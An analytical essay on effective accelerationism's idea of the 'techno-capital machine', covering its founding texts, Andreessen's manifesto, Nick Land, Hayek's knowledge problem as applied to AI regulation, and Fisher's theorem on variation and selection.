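# The techno-capital machine in effective accelerationism

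## What effective accelerationists mean by the techno-capital machine

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want companies and researchers to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as they can, and most of them oppose government attempts to slow or regulate it. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who fear advanced AI, and on accelerationism, a body of theory best known through the English philosopher Nick Land. A user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had founded an AI hardware company. The techno-capital machine, or technocapital, is central to the movement's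 thinking. Effective accelerationists use the term to mean markets and technology as a single process in which each drives the growth of the other. Profits pay for research, research leads to new products, and those products bring in more profits. They hold that nobody can usefully steer this process or should try to.

### The founding texts

The movement's first manifesto, from 2022, is fatalistic in tone. *E/acc rising* (2023), Santiago Cortés's essay on the labels that technologists give themselves, quotes its central claims that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an ...". The manifesto's stated goal is to make a "technocapital singularity" as probable as possible, so that new forms of consciousness can flourish after it. It also calls the universe "an optimization process".

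An optimization process is any process that reliably pushes the world towards states that score higher on some measure, whether or not a mind directs it. For example, when shoppers each join the shortest checkout queue, they push the queues towards equal length, although no shopper cares about equal queues and no manager ordered them. Much of the e/acc picture depends on treating the whole economy as an optimization process, and much of the argument over e/acc is about which measure the economy pushes up.

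In July 2022, Verdon, writing as Beff, and a second pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, laid out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points drawn from the group's conversations. The list opens with physics. The two founders wrote that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy, and that life and intelligence are products of that tendency. This gave them their motive for wanting growth, which they described as following the "will of the universe".

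Verdon and bayeslord argued that many agents acting together can form a larger whole, which they called a "meta-organism", such as a state or a corporation. In their account, meta-organisms in a capitalist system compete for resources, which tend to flow to those that are useful to civilization, the larger whole that contains them all. For example, a bakery whose bread people like earns the money for a second oven, while an unpopular one closes and frees its premises for something else. Millions of such adjustments reshape the economy to capture whatever is useful in its surroundings, and the gains sustain and expand civilization. From this they concluded that capitalism is "a form of intelligence".

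Whether that follows depends on what Verdon and bayeslord meant by intelligence, which they had described a few lines earlier as the ability to find patterns in the environment that help an organism get resources. An economy arguably has this ability, even without a plan or awareness, if a change in prices counts as finding a pattern. Someone who thinks intelligence involves understanding or foresight can accept everything about the bakeries and still reject the conclusion. The claim is therefore fairly modest under their definition, and bold only if "intelligence" is given its ordinary meaning.

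The founders concluded from this picture of an adapting economy that the market should find out what a new technology is good for. They argued that officials who try to control the economy from above work with crude models, see only part of what is going on, and lose information as reports travel up the hierarchy. They held that competition among many different attempts does better, and appealed to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher on variation and natural selection. The process has an "asymptotic limit", a state that it approaches ever more closely, which is what they meant by the technocapital singularity. They said little about what life near that limit would be like. Although they presented their argument as physics, they wrote that e/acc is about "having faith" in the process that leads there.

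In March 2023 the founders discussed these ideas on Twitter with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A listener's transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), records the exchange, though its wording may be approximate. Verdon now applied the term intelligence to the techno-capital machine itself. He argued that it allocates capital to whatever is useful, so anyone who creates something useful over the long run can expect a reward. His example was Elon Musk, who asked what would be valuable to civilization in the long term, chose electric cars and access to space, and became rich.

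Andreessen accompanied the theory with a history, which he presented as his attempt to speak for Nick Land. Writing, mathematics and science came first, then modern financial markets about 500 years ago. Once people combined science with finance to build tools, economic growth, which had been slow and uneven for most of history, took off. On Andreessen's reading of Land, this takeoff was the start of an intelligence explosion, because intelligence began to build up in the technological and financial system as a whole as well as in individual people. He described a modern company, which combines people and machines, as "kind of like a crude AI". He suggested that people have been building AI the hard way for 300 years and are now starting to build it directly.

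Amjad, from the coding company Replit, then remarked that on Land's view all this might not be for the benefit of humanity, and that perhaps it was not for people to decide where the machine went. Andreessen said that in that worldview the machine has its own goals, intelligence and momentum, nothing can stop it, and humanity is its slave, though he did not know whether Land would still put it that way. Amjad answered that for e/acc the machine "keeps giving", and Andreessen agreed: "It's actually good." Amjad said this was what "effective" stood for. Verdon had explained the word differently a little earlier, as being effective in what one contributes to the machine.

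### Andreessen's upward spiral

Seven months later Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, gave the idea its most widely read form. He was by then openly on the movement's side: 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted the letters "e/acc" in his Twitter name and his links to two of its anonymous leaders. The manifesto has a section headed "The Techno-Capital Machine", in which he described an upward spiral. Its steps are these:

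1. People and firms specialize and trade. Andreessen relied here on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's point that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because each hour at the keyboard costs her an hour of surgery.
2. Specialized producers make more with less, and prices fall.
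3. Lower prices free purchasing power. A household that pays less for clothes has money left over, and Andreessen counted this as the same thing as a raise in income.
4. The household wants something else. Human wants are endless, he held, so the spare money turns into new demand.
5. Entrepreneurs create new goods and services to meet that demand, and they employ people and machines to do it. This opens up new kinds of work in which to specialize, and the spiral begins another turn.

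Andreessen described a similar loop for ideas, in which the machine makes natural selection "work for us." In his account, the most productive ideas win, people combine them into better ones, and the results become products that nobody could have made before. He named intelligence and energy as the two basic inputs, and wanted intelligence used to find more energy, which would then power more intelligence.

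The spiral depends mostly on two of its five steps. Prices fall only if competition forces producers to pass their savings on, since a firm without rivals could keep the difference as profit. Andreessen argued that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. Demand recovers only if wants are endless, a claim for which he cited the economist Milton Friedman. Even if both steps hold, the spiral could repeat for centuries without getting faster. For the idea that technology speeds up its own progress, Andreessen drew on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which needs separate evidence. He offered the state of the world in 2019, just before the pandemic, as proof that the spiral works. By his account, more people had jobs then, at higher wages and with a higher material standard of living, than at any earlier time.

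### The five claims

Put together, these texts contain five claims about the techno-capital machine:

1. It is a form of intelligence.
2. It improves itself.
3. It runs on its own momentum.
4. No central authority can steer it well.
5. It serves people.

The five claims are logically independent. For example, a river runs on its own momentum without being intelligent, and a process could improve itself without benefiting anyone. The texts also support some of the claims more strongly than others.

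| Claim | *Notes*, July 2022 | Twitter conversation, March 2023 | *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of intelligence | Yes, of capitalism | Yes, of the machine (Verdon) and of companies (Andreessen) | Yes, of the market economy |
| Improves itself | Yes, by competition and adaptation | Yes, as 300 years of snowballing growth | Yes, as the upward spiral |
| Own momentum | Yes, as a tendency of the universe | Yes (bayeslord); Andreessen only in summary of Land | In part: it "never ends", yet people must propel it |
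| No good central steering | Yes, at most length | Yes (Verdon and bayeslord) | Yes, with an appeal to the economist Friedrich Hayek |
| Serves people | Not as its purpose | Yes (Andreessen and Amjad), after some doubt | Yes, emphatically |

The first manifesto's phrase "cannot be stopped" is the bluntest statement of the third claim. Andreessen was the least committed to it. He wrote that the machine spirals upward continuously, but he also called for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to keep it doing so, which would seem unnecessary if nothing could stop it. Near the end, he quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is open and that everyone shares responsibility for it. Bayeslord, by contrast, had described acceleration in March as something "baked into how the universe operates".

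In the fourth claim, steering means deliberate collective influence on technology. People can change the pace of a technology, choose among its possible directions, or set general rules for everyone who works on it. A town council can steer restaurants in all three ways. It changes the pace when it limits the number of new licences each year. It chooses a direction when it offers cheap rents to family restaurants but not to drive-throughs. It sets a general rule when it requires every kitchen to pass the same hygiene inspection.

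An argument against one form of steering may not apply to others. Andreessen used Hayek's argument against planners who try to run production from the centre, which is very different from setting a hygiene rule. Verdon and bayeslord gave changes in regulation as an example of the top-down interventions they distrusted, so their objection covers general rules as well as plans. Andreessen did not consistently oppose choosing a direction. He praised Project Independence, President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and wrote that "Nixon was right". A national programme to build a thousand plants of one kind is a clear case of steering. Andreessen seems to object mainly to people who want to slow technology down, which is a narrower position than opposing steering in general.

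### Whom the machine serves

The writers disagree most sharply over the fifth claim. Verdon's answer is civilization, or intelligence, whatever body it lives in. He and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds made of silicon would be as acceptable as minds made of cells. They described Verdon as a post-humanist and thought that intelligence would have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. They considered it a mistake to worry mainly about the human form, like placing the Earth at the centre of the universe.

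The critic Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023), reported that Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Verdon also wants to reduce the risk of extinction to "life itself, as a whole", rather than to humanity in particular. He is not hostile to people. Torres quoted him as caring about "the benefit of all", and human flourishing also appears in other e/acc writing. But he treats people as the present carriers of intelligence and expects others to take over from them. He wanted these successors to be conscious, but largely took for granted that they would be. He and bayeslord argued that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution, so nobody need worry about them.

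Andreessen wrote that the techno-capital machine "serves us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". The benefits he had in mind were cheaper goods, higher wages, and in time a population of 50 billion or more. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it produces, with the other 98% going to the rest of society. Even if that figure is right, it does not measure how evenly the 98% is spread or whether everyone ends up better off.

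Andreessen credited the name of the machine to Land and defined it as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) described his lifelong subject as capitalism, AI and the "limits for human agency" that come with them. Andreessen's credit is only half right, because Land's 2017 summary of his views, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes the feedback loop but does not use the phrase "techno-capital machine". Land contrasted circuits that correct themselves, as a thermostat does to keep a room at a set temperature, with runaway circuits, in which each output becomes a stronger input, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound climbs to a howl. On Land's account, modern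 capitalism is a runaway circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other.

Andreessen followed Land up to this point, but Land went on to deny that the circuit has any purpose beyond its own growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master", he wrote. His definition does not include abundance for people. Some left-wing accelerationists had tried to separate good technology from bad capitalism, but Land left no room for this because he counted as capital anything that reliably feeds the acceleration. His position is hard to refute partly because he built it into his definition of capital.

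The essay was consistent with Land's other writing. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recalls that in 1993 he described capitalism as "an invasion from the future". A year later he wrote "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", the line that opens d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. Vincent Lê's *The No-Human Future* (2026) concludes that people who read accelerationism as a promise of near-paradise through technology have misunderstood it. This is plainly right about Land, though it does not settle whether he or Andreessen has the better account of markets. Andreessen knew that his manifesto left out the enslaving version of the machine, because he had described that version himself seven months earlier.

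AI researchers call an AI system aligned if its aims match human values, and unaligned or misaligned if they do not. Some writers have extended the term to markets. An optimization process is unaligned when its target differs from what people want. For example, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish is running an unaligned process. Many callers get the quick help they wanted, but staff hang up on others who have awkward problems. The staff mean them no harm, but hanging up adds to the number of finished calls. An unaligned process can still do a lot of good as long as its target happens to match what people want.

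As Land describes it, the machine is not aligned with human wishes, because its only target is growth. Andreessen in effect believed that growth and human wishes stay aligned, because in a free market an exchange goes ahead only if both buyer and seller gain from it. Verdon would question judging the machine by human wants, because he did not think they should have the last word. Suppose that machines came to run almost the whole economy, energy use rose a thousandfold, and the human population dwindled to a remnant. Verdon could call this a success if the machines were conscious, but by Andreessen's measures it would be a disaster. Land would have expected this outcome, and would not have expected anyone to have a say in it.

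## The case that no central authority knows enough to steer

Of the five claims about the techno-capital machine, the one with the longest history in economics is that no central authority can steer it well. Andreessen took it from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who shared the 1974 Nobel prize and spent much of his career arguing against socialist planning. Hayek's main point was that no planner can ever have all the facts they would need, because those facts are scattered among millions of people. Economists call this the knowledge problem.

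### Hayek's argument

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. In practice, much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A foreman knows that one of his machines stands idle on Thursdays, and a shipping agent knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. They can use this knowledge only if they make the decision themselves or take part in it. A ministry could ask them for statistics, but statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality or location, and the decision may depend on those differences.

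Leaving decisions to the person on the spot creates a new difficulty, because that person knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he explained with the example of tin. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. A cannery then uses less tin or switches to another material, which pushes up the price of that material and leads its users to economize too. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly, although nobody ordered them to and hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He did not think the adjustments were ever perfect, and he accepted that prices work less well when they become rigid.

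Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that competition not only collects existing facts but also brings out facts that would otherwise stay unknown. People hold races because they do not know who will win, and economies need competition for the same reason. Buyers and sellers even have to find out by trying which things count as goods. Many people could not list their most useful skills for a government agency, because they discover what they can do only when they learn through the market what others want. Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition finds hidden facts, since the measurer would have to know them beforehand. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and he thought that history clearly favoured the former.

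In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek used a ball game to explain the limits of prediction. Someone who knew the state of every player's heart, lungs and attention could probably predict the result. Nobody can find all this out, so a spectator who knows the rules can predict only what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called such forecasts "pattern predictions" and thought economists should be content with them. He added that modern computers could easily work out the formulas of an economic theory if someone supplied the data, but that the difficulty was getting the data.

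### The dispute over socialist planning

Hayek developed these ideas in a long argument with socialist economists. Peter Boettke's essay *Hayek and Technosocialism* (2024), published by the free-market think tank IEA, retraces it from Hayek's side. Hayek's mentor Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute in 1920. Mises argued that if the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells factories, machines or materials, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, planners may know they could build a bridge from steel or concrete, but they cannot tell which would cost society more.

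In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. In 1967 Lange added that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second, and that this made the market an outdated calculating device. Boettke answers that calculation was never the obstacle. He cites the Italian economist Enrico Barone, to whom Lange had appealed. Barone showed in 1908 that the equations are simple to solve if the planner already knows how much of each input every product requires. But Barone also wrote that producers can find the cheapest methods only by experiment.

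The idea that computers could plan an economy survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in 2016 that big data and AI might finally make a planned economy possible. In the early 1970s, the British management theorist Stafford Beer had designed a computer system for Chile's socialist government, called Project Cybersyn, to coordinate production without relying on market prices. In *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023), a polemic against Andreessen's manifesto, Kevin Munger calls Beer's approach "a genuine alternative to the market that takes Hayek seriously" and blames the CIA and the Chilean military for destroying it. A reader commented on the essay that Chile's economy was a fiasco even before the 1973 coup. But Beer's team had put only part of the system into use by then, so the state of the economy is poor evidence about whether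 it could have worked.

### The argument in the language of control theory

Verdon and bayeslord made their own case in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system near a desired state by measuring and adjusting it. Their complaints about officials' partial view, crude models and unreliable reports describe familiar problems in that field. Officials with a crude model foresee only the first one or two consequences of a measure. For example, they may foresee that a rent cap will help tenants, and even that landlords will let fewer flats, but not where the people who find no flat will go. Reporting also loses information quickly, since if each of five levels in a hierarchy passes on 80% of what matters, only about a third of it reaches the top. The founders also warned that a corrupt or faulty decision-maker at the top affects everyone below, and that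 officials suppress variety to make a society easier to manage. In the long run, they argued, a static system falls behind one that adapts.

This is partly Hayek's argument in different words, but the two founders drew a stronger conclusion. They claimed that top-down control would fail even if a surveillance state could observe everything, because people would still have to rely on models simple enough for them to understand. Hayek, by contrast, had conceded in 1968 that an economy would produce more than the market does if all knowledge could go into one central computer. The e/acc claim is also odd for a movement that expects machine intelligence to outgrow human intelligence. If firms can use AI models that no human fully understands, a government presumably can too.

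Control theory supports this conclusion less than the argument's use of its vocabulary suggests. Verdon and bayeslord called society a chaotic system, meaning that small differences now can grow into large ones later. This rules out detailed long-range forecasts, but control does not always need a forecast. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the house by measuring only the temperature and continually correcting its errors. Correction works badly when measurements arrive late or the damage is permanent. The argument is therefore strong against trying to design the economy of 2050, but much weaker against trying to keep one known danger below a limit.

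The founders' distrust of models also weakens their own forecast. If nobody can model where the economy is going, nobody can know that it will arrive somewhere good when left alone. Verdon and bayeslord relied on faith in the process instead. Hayek's position is less vulnerable to this objection because he claimed only that competition improves the prospects of people in general, and promised nothing to particular people.

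### The argument applied to AI

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the knowledge problem to AI legislation and finds it more pressing there than anywhere else. When a problem is new and the facts are uncertain, lawmakers feel an urge to take control. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) helps to take the argument apart, because it separates Hayek's point that knowledge is local and often tacit (hard or impossible to put into words) from his points about the speed of change and the role of prices. As an argument against steering AI, it might run as follows:

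1. To steer AI well, an authority must know what AI is worth in each of its uses and what harm it may do.
2. People hold this knowledge in scattered pieces. Much of it is tacit, and some of it nobody has discovered yet.
3. No authority can collect it before it goes out of date.
4. Developers and customers, guided by prices, make better use of it than an authority could.
5. Therefore AI will turn out better if authorities leave it to the market.

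Premise 1 is true of an official who decides how many computer chips should go to hospitals and how many to film studios, but it is not true of every rule. A council can set a speed limit without knowing where each driver is going or how much the journey matters, although it does need some idea of how dangerous the road is.

Scattered knowledge (premise 2) describes what people know about the uses of AI well, but what they know about its dangers less well. A physiotherapist who finds that a chatbot can turn her notes into exercise plans knows something that neither the developer nor the ministry knows. Whether a model can help someone break into a power grid is closer to a scientific question. Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he pointed out that someone would still have to choose them. Much of the evidence about dangers is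 also held by the few companies that build the most powerful models, and an authority that lacks it could get much of it by requiring those companies to hand over their test results.

Collecting knowledge in time (premise 3) is very hard for a technology that changes as fast as AI does. A law that prescribes a particular testing method may be useless for the next generation of models, while one that makes developers pay for the damage they cause will go out of date much more slowly.

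Premise 4, about the superiority of markets, depends on what prices can convey. The price of tin rises because the people who want tin have to pay for it. If a product harms someone who neither buys nor sells it, the harm may not affect its price. The economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi have read Hayek's market as an algorithm rather than a proof that governments should leave markets alone. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarizes their view that how well the algorithm works depends on institutions, competition and the kind of knowledge involved.

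The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people can bear the mistakes they learn from in a market. When a bakery fails, its owner loses money and other bakers learn something. This way of learning does little harm as long as the loss falls mainly on those who took the risk, but it is dangerous if one failed experiment with AI could hurt millions of people. Regulators can make harmful mistakes too, and theirs are often harder to notice, because nobody misses a medicine or a tool that a ban kept from existing.

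### A harm that has no price

Suppose launching an AI product would earn its developer 100 but carries a 1% chance of doing 15,000 worth of harm to people who are neither customers nor investors. The expected harm is 150, so if nobody else gains from the product, the launch makes society worse off by 50 on average. The developer will still go ahead, because it keeps the 100 while the harm falls on other people. Better use of local knowledge would not help, since the developer may know the risk exactly and have no reason to act on it.

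A regulator could charge the developer 150 for the right to launch. The developer would then compare 100 with 150 and cancel. The regulator does not need to know what the product costs or earns, so that judgment stays with the person on the spot, as Hayek wanted. A rival whose product carries the same risk but earns 200 would pay the charge and launch, and society would gain 50. The charge also gives developers a reason to look for safer methods. If the first developer could cut the chance of harm to 0.2% by spending 30 on precautions, the expected harm and the charge would both fall to 30. The developer would then launch and make a profit of 40.

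Someone must still estimate the harm. A rough estimate is enough in this case, because any charge above 100 stops the original launch, so the regulator needs to know only that the chance of harm exceeds two-thirds of 1%. But experts might disagree about a new technology's risk by a factor of ten. One reasonable expert could put the chance at 0.3%, which would justify a charge of 45 and let the launch proceed, while another could put it at 3%, which would justify a charge of 450 and stop it.

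Liability requires the developer to compensate victims after harm occurs. It shifts some of this work to the developer, who estimates the chance of harm, and to a court, which estimates its size once it has happened. But liability fails if the developer cannot pay. A company worth 5,000 can lose no more than 5,000, so its expected payment is 50, and it will launch. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full 15,000 would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. But no insurer could cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurance industry.

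A defender of e/acc could object that the example leaves out the customers. If Andreessen is right that the creators of a technology capture only 2% of its value, a launch that earns its developer 100 creates 5,000, and a charge that stopped it would be a disaster. The objection has some force, but customers who gain that much would usually pay a little more to keep the product, so the developer could raise its revenue by 50 or so to cover the charge, especially if rivals with equally risky products had to pay it too. The objection is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, such as when a company gives away a model that anyone can build on.

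### Commands and general rules

Hayek objected to planning by command but not to rules. In 1945 he defined such planning as directing the whole economy according to one unified plan. In 1968 he compared the market to a game whose rules increase the total winnings without deciding who gets them, and said the market needs private property and the rule of law. In his Nobel lecture he wrote that people who want to improve society should act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for plants, rather than craftsmen, who shape an object.

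Neither lecture specifies how much a gardener may do. Hayek warned in the same lecture that people who overestimate what they know tend to give some authority new powers to coerce others, and that even harmless-looking powers can impede the market. So he would probably have scrutinized any new AI agency. But his argument also lets us judge a policy by how much the authority would need to know about the particular circumstances of each firm and user, and AI policies differ greatly in this respect.

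| Policy | What the authority would need to know | How far Hayek's objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets chips and what they build | The value of every competing use | Fully |
| Approving each product on its merits | The benefits and dangers of each product | Mostly |
| Subsidizing one chosen kind of AI | Which research will pay off | Mostly |
| Banning all models above a fixed size | Whether the danger outweighs everything that larger models would bring | Partly |
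| Requiring the same safety test of every developer | Which dangers matter and how to test for them | Slightly |
| Making developers pay for harm to others | The cause and size of the harm, often after the event | Least |

The size limit is the hardest to classify. It has the form of a general rule, since it applies to everyone alike and is fairly easy to check. But it also rests on a single judgement about the value of products nobody has built yet, which is the sort of knowledge Hayek thought only competition could provide. A supporter of a ban would have to argue that the possible harm is so large, or so permanent, that the ban would be right whatever those products would have been worth.

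Andreessen's version of the argument ignores these distinctions. He wrote that the centre "knows nothing" and that all real information is at the edges, with the people closest to the buyer. Hayek claimed much less, and without this exaggeration his argument is not an objection to liability or to a well-designed safety test.

### Planning inside large firms

Most people in a market economy work in organizations where managers tell them what to do. Munger uses this fact against Andreessen and quotes the economist Herbert Simon's story of a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union. If central planning can never work, the success of so many large companies is puzzling.

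Boettke replies that a company is an organization with a purpose and an owner, while an economy is an order in which millions of people pursue different purposes. A supermarket chain can plan its deliveries because it buys and sells at prices formed in the market outside it, and because it can see from its losses when its plans are bad. Hayek made a similar point in 1945, noting that even the most mechanized factory depends on others for roof tiles and stationery. This is a good answer to the claim that the success of large companies proves a government could plan everything.

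This argument is a weaker defence of leaving AI alone, because only a few large companies build the most powerful AI systems. Most of what Verdon and bayeslord wrote about governments also applies to these companies. Reports lose accuracy on the way to a chief executive, who can be corrupt or wrong. Competitors can correct such errors, but Hayek said in his Nobel lecture that competition produces its results only among "a fairly large number of acting persons". He had also described handing planning over to organized industries as a form of monopoly, halfway between central planning and competition.

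Andreessen recognized the danger of monopolies, giving them the motto "We don't care, because we don't have to", but he trusted markets to prevent them. That trust may be reasonable for the uses of AI, since millions of customers and smaller firms are experimenting. But few independent decision-makers choose which large models to train and how to test them, so Hayek's argument gives a reason to want more competitors there. A government might have to use competition law to get them.

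### Whether AI makes scattered knowledge collectable

Hayek's argument assumes that the person on the spot will always know things that the centre cannot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could change this by turning tacit local knowledge into data that others can own, and by processing far more information than any human manager could.

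Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in slides with the same title, explain the reasoning with a model of a local entrepreneur and a company headquarters. Take the case of a café. It has two assets, the premises and what the manager knows about running it, and neither is worth anything without the other. The manager and headquarters each decide how much effort to invest, and then bargain over the profit. Whoever could do well alone gets a better deal, so ownership gives people a reason to invest. A manager who owns both assets adds effort until

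½V′ + ½g′ = c′

where V′ is what another hour of her effort adds to the joint profit, g′ is what it adds to the profit she could make alone, and c′ is what the hour costs her. If headquarters owns the premises, she can no longer make a profit alone, and ½g′ disappears. Suppose that the hour adds 40 to the joint profit, would add 30 to her profit alone, and costs her 25. As the owner she gains 35 and does the work. As an employee she gains only 20 and does not. Headquarters, for its part, gets no stronger reason to invest from owning the premises, because it cannot run the café without her knowledge. So the business as a whole does better when she owns the café.

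If an AI system can record what she knows, headquarters can own that knowledge too, and could run the café without her. Owning it gives headquarters a stronger incentive to invest, and the best arrangement depends on whether its investment or hers adds more. Headquarters can still handle the knowledge of only so many cafés at once, but as AI raises that number, more decisions move to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

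They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, and point to rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities. But concentration can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI. They also quote a founder of the start-up Gamma, whose employees use AI to do their own data analysis without asking a specialist team. This looks at least as much like decentralization as centralization.

The economist Avi Goldfarb argues for decentralization in a reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He points out that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and that AI could pass it to the café manager. She might then forecast demand as well as a large chain does without needing to belong to one. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. The outcome depends heavily on who gets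 access to the best systems, and Goldfarb expects access to spread quickly, as it did with computers and the internet. He also doubts that a model of a single firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right to doubt this, because the headquarters in the model belongs to a private company that still buys coffee beans at market prices.

Boettke objects more fundamentally to the idea that AI can solve the knowledge problem. He argues that the knowledge people use in markets does not exist outside them, so a computer has nothing to collect. To support this, he compares chess, which computers play expertly because its rules are fixed, with football, which they play badly because players must keep improvising. The comparison is weak because it depends on what machines could do at the time, and machines improve. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept that some knowledge may be hard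 to record, especially knowledge of rare cases and physical skills, but they regard this as a doubt about how powerful AI will become.

The point about undiscovered knowledge is harder to answer. No record can show how many people would give up a holiday to buy a product that does not exist yet, because nobody has had to make that choice. An AI system could make a good guess from people's past behaviour and run its own experiments, but someone would still have to offer the product at a price and see what happened. A central planner with very good AI might therefore be able to run a familiar business, such as a chain of cafés, long before it could replace the people who start new kinds of business.

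Researchers have so far done little to test this. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* uses a simulation to compare a single planner with systems that have several decision-making centres. The simulated economy has fixed recipes for turning inputs into products, but Barone said producers could learn such recipes only by experiment. One limitation, according to the paper, is that its planners and firms do not yet face the same discovery problem. A better test would let both search for new technologies, make irreversible investments, and learn from their failures, according to the paper.

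## The case that variation and selection beat design

Hayek defended competition as a way of discovering things, and effective accelerationists add an argument from biology about what makes the discovery fast. Natural selection requires differences between individuals. If every antelope in a herd were equally good at escaping lions, the lions would have no effect on how fast later generations could run. Verdon and bayeslord argued that companies, products and whole societies likewise adapt faster when they differ more. They called these differences variance and wanted to encourage them "in all variables".

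In his conversation with Andreessen, recorded in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon used the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. China had one policy for the whole country, while American states chose their own. He claimed that the United States therefore found the best balance between caution and economic growth much faster. He offered no figures, and the states were not separate experiments, since infected people travelled between them. But fifty governments that try different policies can at least compare results, which a single government cannot do. Verdon accepted that more variance means "more potential for downside" as well as upside.

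Simple arithmetic gives some support to the case for variation. If ten teams each try a different way of making a better battery, and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 65%. A ministry that backs only the most promising method, with a 30% chance of success, has a 70% chance of ending up with nothing, compared with 35% for the ten teams. Funding ten teams may cost more in total, but each failure costs only one team's budget.

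### Fisher's theorem

The two founders based their claim about speed on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. In their wording, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast something multiplies. For simple replicators, which copy themselves exactly and keep the same growth rate, the theorem becomes a short formula:

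change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

*Maternal-Offspring Interactions*, a paper in evolutionary genetics, derives the same formula for genes in a constant environment. The formula also works for firms. Suppose an industry has three equally common kinds of firm, which multiply their output each year by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2.

| Kind of firm | Growth factor | Share of output this year | Share next year |
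|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 0.9 | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| Steady | 1.0 | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| Growing | 1.2 | 33.3% | 38.7% |

The mean growth factor this year is 1.033. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.0156. The formula therefore predicts a rise of 0.0156 ÷ 1.033, or 0.015. Next year's shares give a mean of 1.048, as predicted. The mean rises because the faster-growing firms now make up more of the industry, even though no firm has become any better.

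If the growth factors were 1.0, 1.03 and 1.07 instead, the mean would still start at 1.033, but it would rise by only 0.0008, about a nineteenth as much. A rule that made the three kinds of firm more alike would therefore slow the rise, even if it left the mean unchanged at first. This is why effective accelerationists think that regulation slows progress even when it does no immediate damage.

### What the theorem leaves out

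Fisher did not claim that average fitness always rises. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, notes that in 1941 Fisher emphatically denied having written about the evolution of mean fitness. His theorem isolates the effect of natural selection from everything else happening at the same time, much as a physicist can isolate the pull of gravity on a ball from air resistance. It also covers only additive genetic variance, the differences in fitness that come from adding up the separate effects of genes. The equivalent for firms would be advantages that a firm keeps or that others can copy. If a restaurant thrives because of the combination of a particular chef and a particular street, opening a second branch may achieve little. If the growing firms in the example were just lucky, their larger share of output would not raise next year's average.

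Fisher had a separate equation for the total change. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, gives it as

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

where M is the population's average growth rate, W is the gain from selection, D is the loss from a worsening environment, and M/C represents crowding. Fisher needed the extra terms because no population can grow faster and faster for ever. As *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* explains, average growth has to be about zero most of the time. If selection adds 0.02 a year and the environment takes away 0.02, a population with zero growth stays at zero, however many unfit individuals die along the way.

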